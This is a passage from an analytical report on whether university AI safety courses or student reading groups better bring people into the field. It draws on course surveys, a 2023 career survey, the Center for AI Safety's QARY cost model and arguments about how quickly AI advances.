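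These are good ratings for new courses, but people who promote such courses as field-building want to know whether students go on to do useful safety work. Harvard came closest to asking this, with a question about whether the course had affected students' plans for study or work. Of the 32 students who answered, 18 chose "very much so" or "quite a bit", and only one chose "not at all". The share of all 65 enrolled students who would choose one of the top two answers could be anywhere from 28%, if nobody who skipped the question would, to 78%, if all of them would.

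The question also didn't measure which way plans had changed. One student now considered AI safety the world's most important problem and wanted to work on it. Another, who focused on understanding what models can do, had concluded that safety research was worth following because it can also produce better models. A third had learned "not to fear the rapid growth of AI". All three could truthfully report that the course had influenced them, but only the first was planning the kind of career the promoters hope for.

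Even students who say they plan to work on safety may not follow through, or may have had the plan before taking the course. In Jay, Natalia and Atticus's *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 1 Introduction*, Jay mentions helping to run Harvard's AI safety student group. If Jay becomes a safety researcher, the course may deserve some credit, but an end-of-term questionnaire can't show how much. Field-builders call this the counterfactual effect, which is the difference a programme makes compared with what its participants would have done without it. A survey that follows people's careers, like one by Coefficient Giving, comes closer to measuring this effect than a course evaluation can.

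The most impressive result from Shibaura has the same problem. One group turned its project into a peer-reviewed workshop paper at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. This shows that a short course without programming can lead to publishable work, but we don't know whether those students would have published something similar anyway, and Tan and colleagues call the case anecdotal. They also acknowledge that their survey was voluntary, relied on students' own judgement and took place only once, with no test before the course for comparison.

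Harvard capped enrollment, so some students presumably completed homework zero and didn't get a seat. Following them for a few years alongside those who got in would give a rough comparison between people with a similar interest in the subject. The comparison would be much more reliable if the staff chose by lottery among applicants whose homework was good enough. Otherwise the strongest applicants would get the seats, and they might have had better careers anyway. Rinberg doesn't mention any plan to do this.

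### Barak's job at OpenAI

A lecturer who works for an AI company has a reason to present its work favourably. Barak disclosed this conflict of interest on the course website and invited anyone who was uneasy to contact the staff or the university. He added that he would count it as a success if graduates worked on safety anywhere, including for OpenAI's competitors. Partway through the term he admitted he wasn't sure how well he was handling the conflict. He could get speakers from OpenAI more easily than from elsewhere, and he knew OpenAI's methods best.

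A reader of that post was surprised that Barak found outside speakers harder to get, and suggested cold emails. The reader had heard of many AI safety programmes that attracted interesting speakers from across the field. Barak replied by naming seven confirmed guests from outside OpenAI. Three worked at Anthropic, one at Google DeepMind, and the others at METR, Redwood Research and Apollo Research, which are independent organisations that study AI risks. The website also named four guests from OpenAI, so eight of the 11 worked for a leading AI company. Inviting OpenAI's rivals makes a course less partial to OpenAI, but it does little for students who want to hear whether any of these companies should be building such systems.

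One Harvard student complained that the course "takes current industry work on AI safety as gospel". The student wanted more debate with the speakers and thought that putting nearly every class on YouTube discouraged controversy. Still, 27 of the 29 respondents who answered a question about expressing their views on controversial topics said they felt comfortable doing so. In the staff's questionnaire, students showed a fairly strong desire for more time to question the guests.

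A commenter on Rinberg's post had a more serious worry, that courses with ties to OpenAI would dismiss concerns about recursive self-improvement in favour of short-term harms that could embarrass the company. OpenAI has said that it wants to develop AI capable of this, meaning AI that helps to build better AI, which then does the same, and the commenter considered the goal extremely dangerous. The website shows that Barak gave the topic its own lecture in 2025. But the readings he assigned for it were mainly forecasts of how quickly AI might progress and what would follow. A student could learn a lot about the prospect from them without ever considering whether a company should pursue it. In 2026 one of the two guests for that lecture was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has publicly criticised the company, so students had a better chance of hearing the objection.

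Another commenter replied that ties to OpenAI were acceptable as long as the lecturer made clear that many reasonable people consider the AI companies' conduct highly irresponsible. The commenter worried less that moderately concerned academics would teach such courses than that very concerned people would never get the chance, because computer science departments rarely appoint them.

Harvard's experience gives that reply some support. The assistant most committed to AI safety advised most of the project groups, but the course needed a professor to get it into the catalogue and bring in well-known speakers. If departments would otherwise offer nothing, a course like Barak's is probably better than waiting for a lecturer with no ties to industry. The case for it would be stronger if some guests argued against the companies' plans and students had time in class to question the others.

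## Courses and student reading groups compared

Student reading groups began several years before most university courses. Their best-known curriculum came out of problems in an informal group in Cambridge, England, that was meeting in 2020 to discuss technical papers on AI safety. Many people wanted to join, but newcomers couldn't follow the discussion and didn't come back, and the regulars kept explaining the same basic ideas. That November an organiser talked to Richard Ngo about this, and he offered to put together an introductory curriculum. Ten leaders of AI safety groups from around the world tried it early in 2021.

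The organisers expected about 50 applications for a second round, held online that summer, but received more than 250. They accepted 168 people and split them into groups of about five, each with a facilitator. The programme became AI Safety Fundamentals (AISF), and many student groups now run their own version.

### The case for courses

Supporters of courses expect them to reach students who would never join an AI safety club. Barak's Harvard course offers some evidence of this, since it included students from science, engineering and law who lived outside the "SF bubble", the San Francisco circle in which people talk about AI constantly. But in *AI Safety Course Intro Blog*, Barak had assumed applicants were "probably aware" that AI might soon change the world profoundly, and some students later said the course had only confirmed interests they already had.

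Student groups also reach newcomers and people who aren't students. In 2022, about 30 of the 33 people who took AISF at Georgia Tech had no previous involvement with the effective altruism group that ran it. In autumn 2025, the university's student-run AI Safety Initiative gave about 22 of its 80 introductory places to people who weren't students. Stanford, by contrast, didn't let even students from other universities audit its course CS120 (Stanford University, 2024).

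The value of the extra reach is also unclear. According to the Georgia Tech group, almost everyone in it who has won a competitive fellowship or is likely to stay in the field showed an interest early on. If that holds elsewhere, the students only a course can reach may be the least likely to change career. But the group deliberately spends its organisers' time on people who seem keen, so the others had less chance to become interested.

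Course credit should lead students to do more work, and the hours they report suggest that it does. Harvard's students estimated that they spent a little over 100 hours on the course across 13 weeks, including lectures. Participants in AISF's summer 2021 round reported 4.8 hours a week in total, or about 34 hours over seven weeks, plus an optional project. Georgia Tech's technical groups in 2025–26 shrank to about half their starting size by the end, and many participants stopped doing the reading.

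Grades may explain only part of this. Rinberg says the Harvard staff enforced the reading lightly and students put a lot of work into the ungraded weekly talks, although he thinks credit and clearer guidance would have made the talks better. Reading groups can also avoid the problem of unread papers by assigning nothing outside meetings, as MAIA does, but they then cover less. Credit probably helps most by freeing up time, because a student can take a course in place of another one, whereas a club adds to a full timetable. Lack of time was the main reason research projects at Georgia Tech's group stalled.

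A lecturer who does research can also tell students when they are wrong, as can a good facilitator. In the forum discussion *Thread*, one AISF participant valued being able to misuse a term or say something that made no sense and be corrected. But facilitators may not know much more than the people they correct. The organisers of the summer 2021 round roughly classed 11 of their 28 facilitators at the level of a computer science undergraduate, and only four as having a doctorate or professional experience in machine learning.

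Professors may lack expertise in AI safety. Yixiong and Parv report in *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* that their group at Georgia Tech struggled for a long time to find research mentors because no professors there were actively interested in AI safety. A machine learning professor without that interest could correct a mistake about how models learn but miss a weak argument about why a model might deceive people. Students may also hesitate to challenge the person who marks their work. Courses are better than reading groups at correcting errors only where the lecturer knows the safety literature or brings in people who do.

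The last argument for faculty-taught courses is that being listed in the university catalogue makes the subject respectable and keeps the course going after its founder leaves. *The role of academia in AI Safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the world relies on universities to tell knowledge from quackery, and that having to publish forces researchers to work on concrete problems. Commenters replied that academia is slow and rewards whatever can be published using current systems. One thought academics might solve alignment in 100 years, but that the world needs a solution in ten. This debate was about research, but a course has a similar weakness if the lecturer drops important topics because colleagues don't yet respect those topics.

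Princeton's course has continued under a new lecturer. In a reply to *Call for suggestions*, a professor who had taught AI safety there two years earlier pointed to a newer version by Peter Henderson, Princeton University's *COS 598A* (2025). No one seems to have taken over CS120 from Lamparth. Student groups lose their leaders every few years as students graduate, and 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, warns in *AI safety fieldbuilding* that these groups can "easily fall apart without strong organisers". Yixiong and Parv tell organisers to write handover documents before they graduate. A permanent professor is still more likely to provide continuity, but a temporary fellow may leave at least as soon as a student would.

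### The case for reading groups

A student can start a reading group within weeks, without a committee's approval. The readings are free online, so the organiser needs only an application form, some publicity, a room and someone to lead the discussion.

A reading group can cost almost no money, but it takes up the organiser's time. One organiser in Christchurch, New Zealand, spent about 150 hours on an eight-week group of around nine people. The most successful student groups do much more than read together, and they are expensive. When the Center for AI Safety modelled a group at a top university in 2023, it assumed a budget of $350,000. Kairos, a nonprofit that supports student groups and runs other training programmes, has raised $50 million for two years of work (Kairos, 2026).

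Reading group organisers can change the readings whenever they like. MAIA posted separate curricula for spring and summer 2026, and Georgia Tech's group is cutting back on technical papers to spend more time on strategy and on why safety matters. Lecturers can usually change the readings too, because most catalogue descriptions are loose enough to allow it. Barak revised Harvard's programme between its first and second years. A lecturer would find it harder to change the length of the course or the way it is assessed.

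The best argument for reading groups is the people students meet there. Adam Kaufman joined an AISF reading group at Harvard and made most of his close friends in it. At a retreat he met Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research. He then applied to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, did it at Redwood and stayed on to work there. Asya Bergal, who works on Coefficient Giving's grants for training and recruitment, tells his story and several like it.

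The leaders of the Georgia Tech group hold about four one-to-one conversations a week with newcomers. Yixiong made Parv, who is now chief of staff at METR, an organiser within about a week of their having dinner together. More than 15 members won paid fellowships or full-time jobs in the field in 2025–26.

Organisers and funders chose to tell these stories, and nobody has counted the dinners that led to nothing. Yixiong and Parv estimated that fewer than 20% of the people who took their introductory programme became engaged members. Friendship can also lead people to accept an argument simply to keep the company of those who believe it. Courses can introduce people too. Harvard's students worked in groups and met researchers from several AI organisations, though a guest who gives one lecture to 70 people is unlikely to know any of them well enough to recommend them for a job.

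### The 2023 career survey

Coefficient Giving has the largest set of evidence on what brings people into the field. In 2023 it surveyed people who worked, or seemed likely to work, on global catastrophic risks, including risks from AI. It asked them to list the four most important influences on their career, without suggesting answers. Bergal published the results in 2026.

| Influence | Respondents who named it (of 329) | Share |
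|---|---|---|
| University group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| AISF online | 5 | 2% |

The published list, which is longer than this table, includes no faculty-taught courses. Every entry on it has at least five mentions, so a few people could have named a course without it appearing.

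Courses did much worse in this comparison, but hardly any existed at the time. Someone already working in the field in 2023 had almost certainly never had the chance to take one.

The respondents were also already in the field or close to it. Coefficient Giving didn't survey students who had joined a university group and then gone into other fields, so the 25% doesn't measure how often a group changes someone's career. The university group row presumably includes effective altruism groups as well as AI safety groups, and it covers friendships, retreats and talks as well as reading, so it isn't a figure for reading groups alone. The row for AISF online, by contrast, is too narrow, since people who took the same curriculum through a student group might well have named the group instead.

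Coefficient Giving also ran the survey partly to judge its own grants, many of which had gone to university groups. That may have influenced whom the staff thought to ask. The survey is still decent evidence that university groups mattered to many people who now do this work, but it doesn't compare the groups with courses.

Alumni counts don't measure how many people joined the field because of a course either. 80,000 Hours reports that BlueDot Impact, the organisation that grew out of the Cambridge programme, has reached more than 7,000 people, and that nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time on AI safety. If the courses made each of those nearly 1,000 people 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot would deserve credit for nearly 100 careers. The 10% is an assumption, and at 1% the total would be about ten.

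### The Center for AI Safety's cost model

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety tried to estimate the counterfactual effect of several student programmes and divide it by their cost. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* explains the method. The unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY: one year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability for machine learning, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (protecting models against hostile inputs). For each participant:

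QARYs = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

Scientist-equivalence is the weight given to a person's job. A scientist counts as 1, a professor as 10, and an engineer or PhD student as 0.1. The integral adds up the next 60 years of the person's career. A year counts for less if the research is less relevant, the person is less productive or has probably left AI, or the work comes later. The Center calculates this total with and without the programme, takes the difference as the benefit, and divides it by the cost in millions of dollars.

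Its simplest example is a programme with ten undergraduates and a budget of $200,000. Each student has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, starting in two years and continuing until year 60. They would work on adversarial robustness with the programme and on something irrelevant to safety without it. Later work is not discounted.

- Each student is worth 0.02 × 58 years = 1.16 QARYs.
- Ten students are worth 11.6 QARYs.
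- Dividing 11.6 by 0.2 gives 58 QARYs per $1 million.

The full model replaces these round numbers with estimates for real programmes. ML Safety Scholars, the Center's own summer programme, came out at 19 QARYs per $1 million and a student group at 140. The group is a composite of expensive, very active ones such as Harvard's and MIT's. The gap between them narrowed with the Center's first adjustment and widened with the next two:

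| What the estimate includes | ML Safety Scholars | Student group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of participants | 190 | 520 | 2.7 |
| Plus chances of a research career | 270 | 470 | 1.7 |
| Plus ability and relevance of research | 1,000 | 2,800 | 2.8 |
| Plus productivity, leaving AI and time discount | 19 | 140 | 7.4 |

In the first row, each participant still counts for 1.16 QARYs, which implies about 55 people in ML Safety Scholars, at roughly $6,000 each, and 155 in the student group, at roughly $2,300 each. The summer programme cost more per person mainly because it paid its students. The Center also thought the programme had changed the relevance of their later research relatively little.

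Most of the remaining gap comes from how soon participants will do research. The Center treats research done a year from now as worth 20% less than research done today, because early work can shape a small field. The student group includes PhD students, who will be doing research soon, while the undergraduates in ML Safety Scholars were years away from it. The student group ranks first of the four programmes the Center compared if the discount rate is very high, and ties for last if it is very low.

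The Center calls most of its inputs first-pass guesses. Reasonable disagreement about which research matters could change a result a thousandfold. Still, the Center had no obvious motive to underrate its own programme, which it had already replaced with Introduction to ML Safety, and it expected the new programme to do better.

Neither figure is an estimate for a faculty-taught course, which wouldn't pay its students as ML Safety Scholars did.

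The simple, undiscounted version of the model gives a rough idea of what a course would have to achieve. Suppose a $40,000 grant pays a lecturer to develop a course that runs three times with 35 students each time, or 105 students in all. One extra researcher is worth 58 QARYs, so 58 QARYs per $1 million means one extra researcher per $1 million. To match that, the grant would have to produce 0.04 of an extra researcher. Spread over 105 students, that is about one student in 2,600 who becomes a safety researcher because of the course.

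The threshold of one student in 2,600, or one in every 75 classes, is low partly because the calculation leaves out everything the university pays for. If staff time and other costs brought the total for three runs to $200,000 (an invented figure), the course would need one student in 525. The course's result also can't be compared with the student group's 140, because only the group's figure discounts later research. No course evaluation could detect an effect this small, so nobody could tell whether a course had met the threshold.

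### If AI advances quickly

A new course may have to wait for the next academic year, and its students may need years more training. The course would be too late to influence the most important decisions about AI if those are made before its students finish training. At the Center's 20% annual discount rate, starting a year later than a reading group would alone reduce a course's value by a fifth.

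The training takes longer than the wait. Yixiong and Parv thought a good first-year student would need at least two years to learn enough for a technical job. An organiser at the University of Chicago replied that it probably takes three or more for someone with no experience to reach a good research organisation. Some people argue that many beginners will never catch up with AI systems that can do research. That worry applies less to policy and communication.

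Kairos used to think that the most promising people in its programmes took one to three years to start having an impact, but in 2026 it estimated five to nine months. It attributes the change mainly to urgency, with people leaving well-paid jobs or dropping out of university to work on AI safety. Kairos raises money to support such people, and its estimate covers only roughly the top tenth of one programme and the top third of another. Their speed is little evidence of how quickly an average student taking a university course would start having an impact, and a university could hardly use students who drop out to advertise a course.

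The Chicago organiser instead argued that student programmes matter most if AI takes more than five years to transform the world, so they should plan for that case. The value of a course for first-year students depends heavily on that timeline. A graduate course depends on it less because, as Yixiong and Parv point out, most graduate students already have the skills and only need to redirect their research.

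### Using both

Georgia Tech's student group has spent two years trying to interest professors. Georgia Tech's *Faculty, Students Pilot AI Crisis Simulation* describes a half-day exercise the group ran in April 2025, in which researchers played governments and AI companies facing a possible bioattack, a cyberattack and rising international tension. Yixiong and Parv say the exercise was one of the few things that attracted senior academics, though some found the scenario ridiculous. That summer the group had six research projects under way in a new scheme with professors as mentors. By mid-2026 at least six academics had verbally agreed to contribute to a research centre for AI safety, and the dean of computing had approved the idea. This work has not yet led to a course, but a department needs interested professors before it can offer one.

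The group would benefit from a course. Its organisers complain that people who finish the introductory programme have no obvious next step. The group set up six research projects for them and expects only two to produce anything publishable. It also encouraged people to try short research projects of their own, but nobody did. A course like Harvard's would give these students supervision, deadlines and time in their timetable, and they would arrive knowing the basic arguments. Students who found the course in the catalogue could then join the group to meet people in the field, or lead its discussions the following year.

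Some participants in the summer 2021 round of AISF asked the organisers to turn it into a degree module. Sophia, at the University of Virginia, came close to this with an independent study advised by Anton Korinek, a professor there. The readings came mainly from the 2022 AISF curriculum, and Sophia also discussed them with a reading group.
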